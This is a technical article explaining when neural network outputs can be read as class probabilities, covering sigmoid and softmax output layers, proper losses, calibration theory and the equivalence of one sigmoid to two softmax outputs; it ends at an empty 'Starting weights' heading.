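# Neural network outputs as class probabilities: one output for two classes, one output per class, and how calibration is checked

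## What does it mean to read a network's output as a class probability?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, or photographs into the kinds of object they show. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with labelled examples. The last layer of the network produces one or more numbers, which people commonly read as probabilities, so that an output of 0.7 for spam means a 70% chance that the e-mail is spam. Under this reading, the output should equal the posterior probability P(class | x), the probability of the class given the input x. The prior probability, or class frequency, is how common the class is among all inputs.

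Whether a network's output can correctly be read as a class probability depends on how the output layer works, how training went and what data the network is later used on. The arithmetic inside the network does not guarantee that this reading is right.

### One input, from features to decision

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a classifier small enough to compute by hand. The input is a short film review, and the task is to decide whether it is favourable. Six features describe it. The review has three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. It contains the word "no" (which counts as 1), three first- or second-person pronouns and no exclamation mark (0), and the logarithm of its length is 4.19. Each feature has a weight, and a constant called the bias comes on top:

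z = 2.5 × 3 − 5.0 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 2.0 × 0 + 0.7 × 4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833

The sum z, called the logit, can be any real number, so it cannot be a probability. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1, here 0.70. The unfavourable class gets the remaining 0.30. The classifier then labels the review favourable because 0.70 is above 0.5.

Inverting the sigmoid converts a probability p back to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 therefore corresponds to even odds, a logit of 0.833 to odds of about 2.3 to 1, and adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

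This small classifier is a logistic regression, a method much older than deep learning, and a person chose its features. A neural network learns its own features in its earlier layers. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) describes a network with one sigmoid output as, in essence, a logistic regression on the features its hidden layers have learned.

Training compares the network's output with a target that contains only 0s and 1s, never intermediate values such as 0.7. In a two-class problem, the target is 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. With more classes, the target is a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

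A loss function measures how far the output lies from the target. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the film review, with an output of 0.7, it is 0.36 if the review was favourable and 1.2 if it was not. Squared error is the square of the difference between output and target, which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. The two losses differ most when the network is confident and wrong. An output of 0.999 for a class that turns out wrong has a squared error just under 1, the most a single output can incur, but a cross-entropy of 6.9, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. Both losses are proper scores, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. This is why training on zeros and ones can produce probabilities.

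### Three output designs

Designers of classifiers choose between three common output layers, and each fits a different question.

- Single sigmoid: "is it this class?" The network has one output unit for a two-class problem, and the second class gets one minus the output. The film review is an example: a logit of 0.833 gives 0.70 for favourable and 0.30 for unfavourable.
- Softmax: "which one of these?" The network has one output unit per class. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum, so the outputs add up to one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses the case of an object in the sky that is a star, a galaxy or a quasar. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 0.5 and −3.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.05, which sum to 9.09, and the outputs are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.
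- Independent sigmoids: "does each label apply?" There is again one output unit per class, but each has its own sigmoid. Bhaskhar (2020), in *Interpreting logits*, gives the example of film genres, since one film can belong to several. Take the same three logits, now for comedy, romance and horror. The outputs are 0.88, 0.62 and 0.05.

The genre outputs can add up to more than 1 because a film can have several genres. Here they add up to 1.55, which is the average number of these labels that such a film carries if the three probabilities are right. The middle logit of 0.5 became 0.18 for the galaxy, through the softmax, and 0.62 for the romance, through a sigmoid, so interpreting a logit requires knowing which function follows it. Raising one logit lowers every other output in a softmax but leaves the other outputs unchanged with independent sigmoids.

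With a softmax, only the output for the true class enters the cross-entropy loss directly, so if the object is a star, the loss is −ln 0.81, or about 0.21. With independent sigmoids, every output contributes a term. For a romantic comedy without horror, the loss is −ln 0.88 − ln 0.62 − ln 0.95, or about 0.66.

A softmax layer can have a very large number of outputs. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next word of a text is also classification, with one class for each word in the vocabulary, and large language models make their predictions this way.

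### Calibration

Outputs between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 have the form of probabilities, but softmax turns any list of numbers into such outputs, including the logits of a network with random weights. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of correction methods, describes the predictions of modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match observed frequencies.

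Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. On the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. For a two-class classifier, with Y = 1 when the input belongs to the class, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | output = q) = q

for every value q that the classifier produces. (With more than two classes there are several versions of the condition, some stricter than others.)

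A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of rain forecasts from 1920 that illustrates the check. Rain was forecast with a probability between 40% and 49% on 15 occasions, and it followed on 8 of them, or 53%. That is slightly more often than forecast, but 15 cases are too few to conclude much.

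Accuracy measures only how often the decision is right. In a two-class problem, the decision depends on which side of 0.5 the output falls. Changing every output above 0.5 to 0.99 and every output below it to 0.01 would therefore leave the accuracy the same but make the outputs meaningless as probabilities. Real classifiers can also have similar accuracy but differ in how well their probabilities match observed frequencies. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, sorted support requests into eight categories with several methods. Logistic regression was right on 84.7% of the test tickets and a support vector machine on 86.3%. The average gap between confidence (the probability given to the predicted class) and observed frequency was 0.107 for logistic regression and 0.046 for the support vector machine.

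A classifier can be calibrated without finding the true posterior of each input. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%. Both can be calibrated because they put tomorrow in different groups of days, and calibration concerns only the average within each group. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, call the stronger property, a correct probability for every single input, instance-wise calibration. Outside synthetic data, nobody can check this property directly, since a particular input usually appears only once, with one label. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) states that it is by definition impossible to validate empirically that a classifier has it. One response is to stop treating the true posterior as the goal. *A Unifying Perspective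 on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that prediction methods construct, and ties their usefulness to a form of calibration over a finite set of predictions.

However, calibration alone is a weak requirement. Shaker and Hüllermeier imagine a football forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance in every match. If home teams do win 60% of matches, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one match from another. The same is true in any classification problem of a model that always outputs the class frequencies.

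A proper score does reflect the difference. In a toy problem from Shaker and Hüllermeier, half of all cases are positive, and a constant forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.50, summed over the two classes. A second predictor splits the cases into two groups. It gives the positive class a probability of 0.8 in one group, where the true rate is 0.75, and 0.2 in the other, where the true rate is 0.25. It is slightly miscalibrated, but its expected error is only 0.38.

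Gupta's experiment accidentally produced a constant forecaster. One of the systems was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which received a few examples in its prompt and had to report a confidence with each answer. It reported 1.000 for every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then recalibrated the confidences, adjusting them with separate labelled data without changing the model. Every 1.000 became 0.480, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.541 to 0.021. But the adjusted confidence was still the same for every ticket, so it could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

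### What the numbers are for

Calibration matters mainly when people want more from a classifier than its best guess. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, argued for wanting more by dividing classification into two stages, inference and decision. The network first estimates the class probabilities, then a separate rule uses them to choose an action, so the rule can change without retraining the network.

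The simplest rule picks the most probable class, which makes the fewest errors if the probabilities are right. Errors often have unequal costs, though. Bishop's example is medical screening, where passing a tumour as normal may cost a life and the opposite mistake costs some further tests. Let p be the probability of the positive class, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting as if the case is positive has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and acting as if it is negative has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The first is the smaller when p exceeds

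C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, false alarms are four times as bad as misses, so the threshold rises to 0.8. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9, so the threshold for carrying one is 0.1. They add that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold as someone who knows the true probabilities. If the forecast is uncalibrated, that threshold may not be right, and the right one has to be found by trial and error on labelled data.

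Probabilities from several classifiers can also be combined. Suppose that one network classifies a patient from an image and another from a blood test, that the disease affects 10% of patients, and that each network gives it a probability of 0.7. Bishop's method divides each network's outputs by the class frequencies, to isolate the contribution of that network's evidence, and then multiplies the results. Here each test has raised the odds of disease from 1 to 9 up to 7 to 3, a factor of 21. Applying both factors to the original odds gives 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98, whereas averaging the outputs would give 0.7. The calculation requires that the tests be independent among the sick and among the healthy, and that the outputs be probabilities, because multiplication compounds any error in them.

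A system can also hand doubtful cases to a person. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) observes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that physicians expect a medical prediction to come with some measure of confidence, so that they can judge whether to trust it. In Gupta's example, automatically sending a support ticket to the right place costs nothing, having a person sort it costs 1, and sending it to the wrong place costs 5. If p is the probability that the ticket goes to the right place, automatic routing is worthwhile under these illustrative costs when 5 × (1 − p) is at most 1, which means when p is at least 0.80.

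For logistic regression, the best threshold on separate labelled data was 0.60, not 0.80. It cut the average cost per test ticket from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of wrongly routed tickets from 15.3% to 3.5%, with people sorting 29.5% of tickets by hand. The two thresholds differ because the classifier was poorly calibrated. Gupta's figures imply that tickets with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 went to the right place about 85% of the time, so the confidences were too low. Applying the 0.80 threshold without correcting them would have sent people many tickets that the classifier could have routed safely, at an average cost of 0.556 per ticket.

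## Why does training on 0/1 labels produce probability estimates?

Training targets are only ever 0 or 1, so a network cannot learn an output of 0.9 by copying them. Such an output arises because cases with the same input can have different labels. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, give a small example. A hundred patients have the same symptom, and 90 of them have a certain disease. If the symptom is the only input, the network computes the same output q for all 100 patients, while the target is 1 for 90 of them and 0 for the other ten. The average squared error is

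0.9 × (1 − q)² + 0.1 × q²

Suppose a network gives the same output q for a group of patients, 90% of whom have the label 1 and the rest 0. The average squared error is 0.10 if q = 1 and 0.25 if q = 0.5. It is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is 0.09, even though 0.9 doesn't equal any patient's label.

### Squared error

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, prove the general result. Let t be the target and q the network's output for an input x, and let E[… | x] be the average over all cases with that input. For a fixed x the output is a fixed number and only the target varies, so expanding the square gives

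E[(q − t)² | x] = q² − 2q E[t | x] + E[t² | x]

Adding and subtracting the square of E[t | x] turns this into

E[(q − t)² | x] = (q − E[t | x])² + Var(t | x)

The last term is the variance of the labels among cases with this input. It does not contain q, so changing the weights cannot change it. The other term is zero when q equals E[t | x] and positive otherwise. Averaged over all inputs, the expected loss is a fixed amount plus the mean squared distance between the outputs and E[t | x]. A network that minimises the loss therefore also minimises that distance, even though the training data does not contain E[t | x].

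With targets of 0 and 1, this average is a probability:

E[t | x] = 1 × P(t = 1 | x) + 0 × P(t = 0 | x) = P(class | x)

In the patient example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the minimum found above. An output of 0.5 adds 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

When a network has several outputs, the loss is the sum of their squared errors. The derivation applies to each term separately, so it holds for any number of outputs. It also does not require that exactly one target be 1. Richard and Lippmann note that with any binary targets, each output estimates the probability that its own target is 1. The result therefore applies to the film genres of the previous section as well as to classifying an object as a star, galaxy or quasar. When the classes are mutually exclusive, the ideal outputs add up to 1 because the true probabilities do, whether or not the output layer forces them to.

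A 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart already contained the two-class version of this result. Richard and Lippmann returned to it because many researchers still treated outputs as yes-or-no values that should be near 0 or 1, and took anything in between as a sign that the network needed more training. Where classes overlap, an intermediate output may be correct. Bishop warns against the common remedy of extra training on cases whose outputs are far from their targets, because it changes the label frequencies. If someone added a second copy of the ten healthy patients to the training set, 90 of 110 cases would be ill, and the best output would fall from 0.90 to 0.82.

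### Cross-entropy

The argument for cross-entropy has the same structure. Write p for P(t = 1 | x). Averaged over all cases with input x, the loss of one output is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This also splits into a part that depends on the output and a part that does not:

[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The second bracket is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the label is for this input, and it takes the place of the variance. The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The derivative of the loss with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so both the loss and the divergence are smallest at q = p.

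The average cross-entropy over the 100 patients is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is 0.325. It rises to 0.693 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.999 it is 0.692, because each of the ten healthy patients then has a loss of 6.9.

With a softmax, the average loss over cases with input x is −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the true probability of class k and qₖ is the network's output for it. The same split gives Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) plus the entropy, so the minimum is again at qₖ = pₖ for every class. Softmax makes the outputs sum to one, and this minimum meets that constraint because the true probabilities also sum to one. The constraint is necessary because without it a network could bring the loss to zero by giving every class an output of 1.

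The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit shows how training reaches the minimum. Bishop shows that for cross-entropy with a sigmoid or a softmax, this derivative is the output minus the target. Suppose the output for the 100 patients is currently 0.7. The 90 ill patients each contribute 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, for a total of −27, and the 10 healthy patients each contribute 0.7, for a total of 7. The sum is negative, so gradient descent, which changes the weights to lower the loss, raises the logit. At an output of 0.9, the totals are −9 and 9, which cancel, so the logit stops moving.

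### Which losses work

Squared error and cross-entropy are both proper scores, and Miller and colleagues worked out what all such losses have in common. For targets between 0 and 1, a smooth loss has its expected minimum at E[t | x] exactly when its derivative with respect to the output has the form

G(q) × (q − t)

where G(q) is positive and does not depend on the target. Averaging over cases with the same input replaces t with E[t | x], and the derivative is then zero only at q = E[t | x]. For squared error G is the constant 2. For cross-entropy it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1. The two losses therefore have the same ideal output but penalise departures from it differently.

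Many reasonable-looking losses fail this condition. Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, consider the absolute error raised to a power R. Only R = 2 gives probabilities. Higher powers move the outputs towards 0.5, and powers between 1 and 2 move them towards 0 or 1. For the 100 patients, their formula gives a best output of 0.68 when R is 4 and 0.99 when R is 1.5. The outputs still rank the classes correctly, so the decisions would be as good as with R = 2. Hampshire and Pearlmutter also describe losses that reward a network only for giving the correct class the highest output. A network trained this way can make the best possible decisions without estimating the probabilities, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network was trained with a proper score.

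### Simulations with known probabilities

These proofs concern the lowest possible expected loss, which real training may not reach. Richard and Lippmann tested how close networks come to the true class probabilities, using artificial problems with one numerical input for which they could calculate those probabilities. In a three-class problem, the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same width but a different centre. In a two-class problem, each class is an equal mixture of two such distributions, centred at −4 and 2 for one class and at −2 and 4 for the other. The classes interleave, so the probability of the first class falls, rises and falls again as the input increases, a curve that logistic regression on this input could not reproduce.

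Their main network was a multilayer perceptron, the standard kind of layered network, with 24 hidden units and a separate sigmoid output for each class. They trained it with squared error on 4,000 samples per class. Its outputs were close to the true probabilities for common inputs but less accurate for rare ones, because rare inputs contribute little to the average loss. Two other networks did worse on rare inputs. The outputs of a radial basis function network, whose hidden units are active only near particular input values, dropped to zero regardless of the true probability, and the outputs of a polynomial network became erratic.

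Training did not require the perceptron's outputs to add up to one, but their sum was close to one for every input. For the other two networks, the sum was close to one only where inputs were common.

Richard and Lippmann compared squared error, cross-entropy summed over separate outputs, and the softmax loss. All three gave similar accuracy, though the softmax loss was slightly better in one region of rare inputs. Each loss needed a carefully chosen step size (the size of the weight changes during training), and small variations in it affected the estimates. The estimates got worse with smaller training sets (3,000 and then 1,000 samples per class) and with smaller hidden layers (12 and then 4 units).

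Richard and Lippmann present these results as plotted curves, without error figures, and their problem, with one input and thousands of samples, is far easier than classifying images or text. But the curves show that ordinary training can come close to the true class probabilities when data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. Bishop gives a similar illustration for a network with a single sigmoid output and five hidden units, trained with cross-entropy.

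Richard and Lippmann also suggest two checks that do not require the true probabilities. The outputs for mutually exclusive classes should sum to about one, and the average output for each class should equal the frequency of that class in the training data. Both are weak tests today. Softmax outputs always sum to one. Networks trained with cross-entropy pass the second test almost automatically, because the derivative of the loss with respect to an output unit's bias is the average of output minus target. This derivative is zero at a minimum, so the two averages agree on the training data. The forecaster who gives every home team a 60% chance would also pass the second test if home teams won 60% of the games.

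### Softmax and an early alternative

Softmax came from speech recognition, where a system combines the class probabilities for successive stretches of sound. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms* (1990), Bridle argued that separate sigmoids suit yes-or-no events but not a choice of one class among several, because their outputs need not sum to one. Bridle proposed using softmax instead, and named it that because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value.

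Bridle also replaced squared error with cross-entropy, and gave an intuitive reason. Suppose the classifier picks each label at random, using its outputs as the probabilities. The chance that it labels the whole training set correctly is then the product of its outputs for the correct classes, and minimising cross-entropy maximises this product. Bridle called softmax and cross-entropy "natural partners" because the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is output minus target.

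*Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, by Denker and LeCun, describes a network with ten outputs that read handwritten digits. The training targets obeyed the rules of probability, but this did not guarantee that the outputs would be positive and sum to one. Denker and LeCun tried building softmax into the network and reported "numerous difficulties". They preferred to train the network without that constraint and convert its outputs to probabilities afterwards.

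For the conversion, they ran a calibration set of labelled digits, separate from the training and test data, through the trained network. To find the probability that a new image shows a 3, they estimated the share of 3s among calibration digits with similar outputs. Comparing ten outputs is manageable, but comparing the roughly 400 input values of each image would fail, because density estimates need exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows. The method also widens the range of outputs that count as similar when limited training data leave the network's weights uncertain. After several approximations, the formula becomes a generalised softmax in which each class has its own scale, calculated from the data.

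Richard and Lippmann found that their perceptron's outputs summed to nearly one without being forced to, and thought that forcing them might be unnecessary. But the individual outputs can still be wrong even when their sum is correct. Denker and LeCun's method has the advantage of relying on what a particular trained network does with new labelled data rather than on how close training came to the ideal.

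### Why the proof does not guarantee calibration

The expectations in the derivation are taken over all the cases the network could process, but training uses a finite sample. Miller and colleagues point out that the probabilities in their result are then the relative frequencies in the training set. With 100 patients for one symptom, the training frequency is a reasonable estimate. In most real data, however, every input is different, so each occurs once and its label frequency is exactly 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to fit every case separately minimises the training loss by reproducing the labels, and its outputs near 0 and 1 then do not indicate how often it will be right on new cases.

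This can happen even to logistic regression. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) explains that if there are more features than training cases and the features separate the two classes perfectly, the cross-entropy has no minimum. It keeps falling as the weights grow, and the sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1.

A model can also be too simple to represent the true probabilities. Miller and colleagues prove that such a model still comes as close to them as it can, as measured by the loss. But even with unlimited data, the closest available model may be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that logistic regression is not always well calibrated, although the user guide of the software library scikit-learn has claimed that it is by default because it optimises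 cross-entropy directly.

Their counterexample has one input, x, and two equally common classes. Inputs of the negative class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the positive class between −1 and 3. The true probability of the positive class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest expected cross-entropy is approximately the sigmoid of 1.45x, which rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1. The classifier is therefore overconfident when it outputs 0.75, because that input lies in the overlap, where the true probability is 0.5. It is underconfident when it outputs 0.85, because that input lies above 1, where the true probability is 1.

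A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here, and logistic regression could produce it by setting the weight to zero. But the constant has an expected cross-entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the S-shaped curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities. Minimising the loss moves the model away from the constant because separating the classes lowers the loss more than miscalibration raises it.

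Training may also stop before reaching the minimum. The sensitivity to step size in Richard and Lippmann's simulations, which used a network with one input and 24 hidden units, is a mild example.

### Overconfidence in a correct model

Logistic regression can be overconfident even when the model has the right form and there are many more training cases than weights. Bai and colleagues prove this for independent Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model. They assume n training cases and d features, with n much larger than d, and training that minimises cross-entropy without any penalty on large weights. In the limit where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, the fitted model is overconfident at every output above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. By symmetry, its outputs below 0.5 are too low.

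The cause is the error in the fitted weights. Let z be the logit that the fitted model computes for an input. Among all the inputs with this fitted logit, the true probability of the positive class averages

E[sigmoid(a × z + b × Z)]

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The factor a depends on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the true one, and b grows with that angle. Bai and colleagues' analysis shows that a is below 1 when d/n is small, so the true logits are on average closer to zero than the fitted ones. In addition, the true logits vary around their average, because the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction. For positive logits the sigmoid flattens out as it rises, so a logit that is too low costs more probability than an equally large error upwards gains.

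An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A fitted logit of 2 gives an output of 0.88. If a is 0.9, the average true logit for inputs with this output is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86. If half of these inputs have a true logit of 0.8 and the other half 2.8, their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.94, which average only 0.82.

This differs from the classical theory, in which the number of features stays fixed as the data grow and the calibration error at a given output is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues argue that letting the number of features grow with the data is closer to modern practice. They checked their result in simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 training cases. The fitted models were overconfident at every sample size, more so with fewer cases, and the simulated curves closely matched the theoretical ones.

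They also tested a case outside their assumptions, using five classes from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. The training set had 25,000 images with 3,072 features each. Logistic regression with one output per class was overconfident on the real labels. It was even more overconfident when they replaced those labels with random ones drawn from a fitted logistic model, which guaranteed that the model's form was correct. A wrong model form therefore cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

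The theorem covers only unpenalised training, and Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights will generally reduce the error. Overconfidence is also not inevitable, since they constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the fitted model underconfident, though only for outputs between 0.50 and 0.51. Their result concerns linear models, so for deep networks it only suggests one source of overconfidence among several. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) presents it alongside the more common explanation that large models memorise their training data.

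### When minimising a proper score does give calibration

Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing can lower its expected loss, for any proper score with a unique minimum. Post-processing here means replacing every output q with some function of q alone. A model can meet this condition even if its outputs are far from the true probabilities.

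If 70% of the cases with an output of 0.7 are positive, 0.7 is the best single number for this group, because the loss is a proper score. If only 60% are positive, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. The same reasoning applies to every other output. In the example with the overlapping classes, changing outputs between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, higher ones to 1 and lower ones to 0 reduces the expected cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.35. Logistic regression cannot make this change because its logit must be a weighted sum of the features.

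Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gradual post-processing, in which the correction q′ − q changes by no more than q itself does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such a correction can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

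E[(t − q) × h(q)]

over all functions h that take values between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. This is zero when the model is perfectly calibrated. Their theorem is

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If a model outputs 0.6 for every toss of a fair coin, its smooth calibration error is 0.1. Changing the output to 0.5 lowers the expected squared error by 0.01, which is exactly the lower bound. By the same bound, if no gradual correction can lower a model's expected squared error by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

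For cross-entropy, a similar two-way bound holds, but only if the corrections apply to the logits. Otherwise a small calibration error could accompany a very large gap, because cross-entropy can grow without limit as outputs approach 0 or 1.

These results cover only two classes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the exact equivalence to language models, which assign probabilities to whole sequences of words. Different sequences can express the same answer, so the paper first groups them using a "collapsing function". The model's confidence in the grouped answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment in a certain family lowers the cross-entropy. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every sequence by an exponential factor, then rescales the results to sum to one. A more general version of the theorem covers any proper score and calibration of the whole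 list of class probabilities. Like the two-class theorem, it gives a condition for calibration but does not prove that training produces a model that meets it.

Błasiok and colleagues offer reasons why deep networks might satisfy the condition. A few extra layers can gradually correct the logit. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training would probably find it, as would a developer who adds a layer and trains again. They prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that finds the best trade-off between squared error and a penalty on complexity. If a correction never raises the penalty by more than λ, the resulting model has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. They have no such proof for networks trained by gradient descent, and they call the connection heuristic.

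Their theory also assumes that the loss is the expected loss on new cases. If a network has memorised a small training set, its loss on that set may be impossible to lower further, even though a simple correction would lower its loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated, and why models trained on far larger datasets can be better calibrated. Bai and colleagues' logistic regression has a milder form of the same problem. Its weights minimise the training loss, but shrinking its logits slightly would lower the loss on new cases.

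## For two classes, is one sigmoid output the same as two softmax outputs?

A two-class problem can use one sigmoid output or two softmax outputs. The two designs can compute exactly the same probabilities, with the same loss. Trained networks may still differ, because the same step size, spread of starting weights or weight penalty affects two sets of output weights differently than one.

### The equivalence

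Let z₁ and z₂ be the two logits. The softmax output for class 1 is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z₁) gives

1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))) = sigmoid(z₁ − z₂)

With logits of 1.2 and −0.3, the exponentials are 3.320 and 0.741, so the softmax output for class 1 is 3.320/4.061 = 0.818. The sigmoid of the difference between the logits, 1.5, is also 0.818, so class 2 gets 0.182 either way.

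Adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. Logits of 11.2 and 9.7 also give the first class a probability of 0.818. Subtracting z₂ from both logits leaves z₁ − z₂ and 0, so the network doesn't need a second output. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the last output of a softmax redundant, since the others determine it.

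The same subtraction works on the weights. Let h be the features that the hidden layers compute, so that z₁ = w₁·h + b₁ and z₂ = w₂·h + b₂. A single output with weights w₁ − w₂ and bias b₁ − b₂ then computes z₁ − z₂ for every input. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, describe the single weight vector as this difference and credit the relationship to Bridle. Adding a second output whose weights and bias are all 0 converts the single-output design to a two-output one. Since neither conversion requires retraining, both designs can represent the same probabilities.

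The two designs also have equal losses. In the example, both have a loss of −ln 0.818 = 0.20 if the true class is 1 and −ln 0.182 = 1.70 if it is 2. *Preparation 5*, a page of course notes from Calvin University, explains that the formula for a single output, −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q), is the softmax loss written for the pair of outputs q and 1 − q.

The second output is also redundant in at least one modified softmax. *Probability Bounding* (2025) studies a version that keeps every output between a lower and an upper limit. With two classes, this version reduces to an ordinary sigmoid with its output clipped. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.9, the output stays between 0.1 and 0.9, because one class cannot fall below 0.1 without the other exceeding 0.9.

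### What the separate logits mean

The logit of a single sigmoid output is the logarithm of the odds, but with two softmax outputs, only the difference between the logits is. If the logit for class 1 is 1.2, we can't determine that class's probability without knowing the other logit.

In *The best of all worlds*, Moustakidis, Moustakidis and colleagues (2026) read more into the second output than this. They trained networks to separate gravitational-wave signals from detector noise, and allowed either output layer. They write that a single output does not explicitly model the noise class, while two outputs let the network learn separate representations of noise and signal. They think this can help when noise has a complex structure or when users need calibrated probabilities.

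The algebra does not support this. Both softmax output units use the same hidden features, and only the difference of their logits affects the probabilities or the loss. The sigmoid output's single logit already compares signal with noise. Moustakidis and colleagues add that the sigmoid output and the softmax output for the signal class are not guaranteed to be identical. That is true of networks trained separately, even when they have the same output layer and differ only in their random starting weights.

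Softmax discards the average of the two logits, which varies from input to input and could in principle help a method that corrects the probabilities after training. Berta and colleagues compared raw logits with probabilities as inputs to such methods, and found that using only the probabilities was no worse on their benchmarks. For temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, the squared errors agreed to the fifth decimal place. This is expected, because a constant added to every logit still cancels in the softmax after the division.

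### Step size

Let q be the output for class 1 and t its target. The cross-entropy derivative, output minus target, is q − t for z₁ and (1 − q) − (1 − t) for z₂, which equals −(q − t). One step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore makes these changes:

w₁ changes by −η(q − t)h

w₂ changes by +η(q − t)h

w₁ − w₂ changes by −2η(q − t)h

Each training step changes the weights of a single sigmoid output by −η(q − t)h. With the same step size, the two-output design changes w₁ − w₂, the difference that determines the class probabilities, by twice as much. The sum w₁ + w₂ never changes, because the changes to w₁ and w₂ cancel. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that the changes for all classes also add up to zero when squared error is applied to a softmax.

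If the true class is 2 and one training step of size 0.1 adjusts only the biases, the earlier logits of 1.2 and −0.3 become 1.118 and −0.218. Their sum is still 0.9, but their difference falls from 1.5 to 1.336, which lowers the output for class 1 from 0.818 to 0.792. With the same step, a single logit of 1.5 would fall only to 1.418, giving an output of 0.805.

These differences accumulate over training. Suppose a network has only a bias for each output and is trained on the 100 patients of the previous section, 90 of whom are ill. Both designs start from logits of 0 and use a step size of 0.1. After 20 steps on the average loss, the single sigmoid output is 0.65 and the softmax output for illness is 0.74. Both will eventually reach 0.9, but the softmax output is closer if they are compared after a fixed number of steps like this. A larger effective step can be a disadvantage on perfectly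 separable training data, where the logits grow without limit, because the network becomes overconfident sooner.

The discrepancy affects only the last layer. The gradient with respect to the hidden features is (q − t)(w₁ − w₂) for two outputs and (q − t)w for one, where w is the single weight vector, so the gradients are the same if w = w₁ − w₂. Doubling the step size for the last layer of the one-output network, and leaving the other layers unchanged, therefore removes the discrepancy.

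### Starting weights

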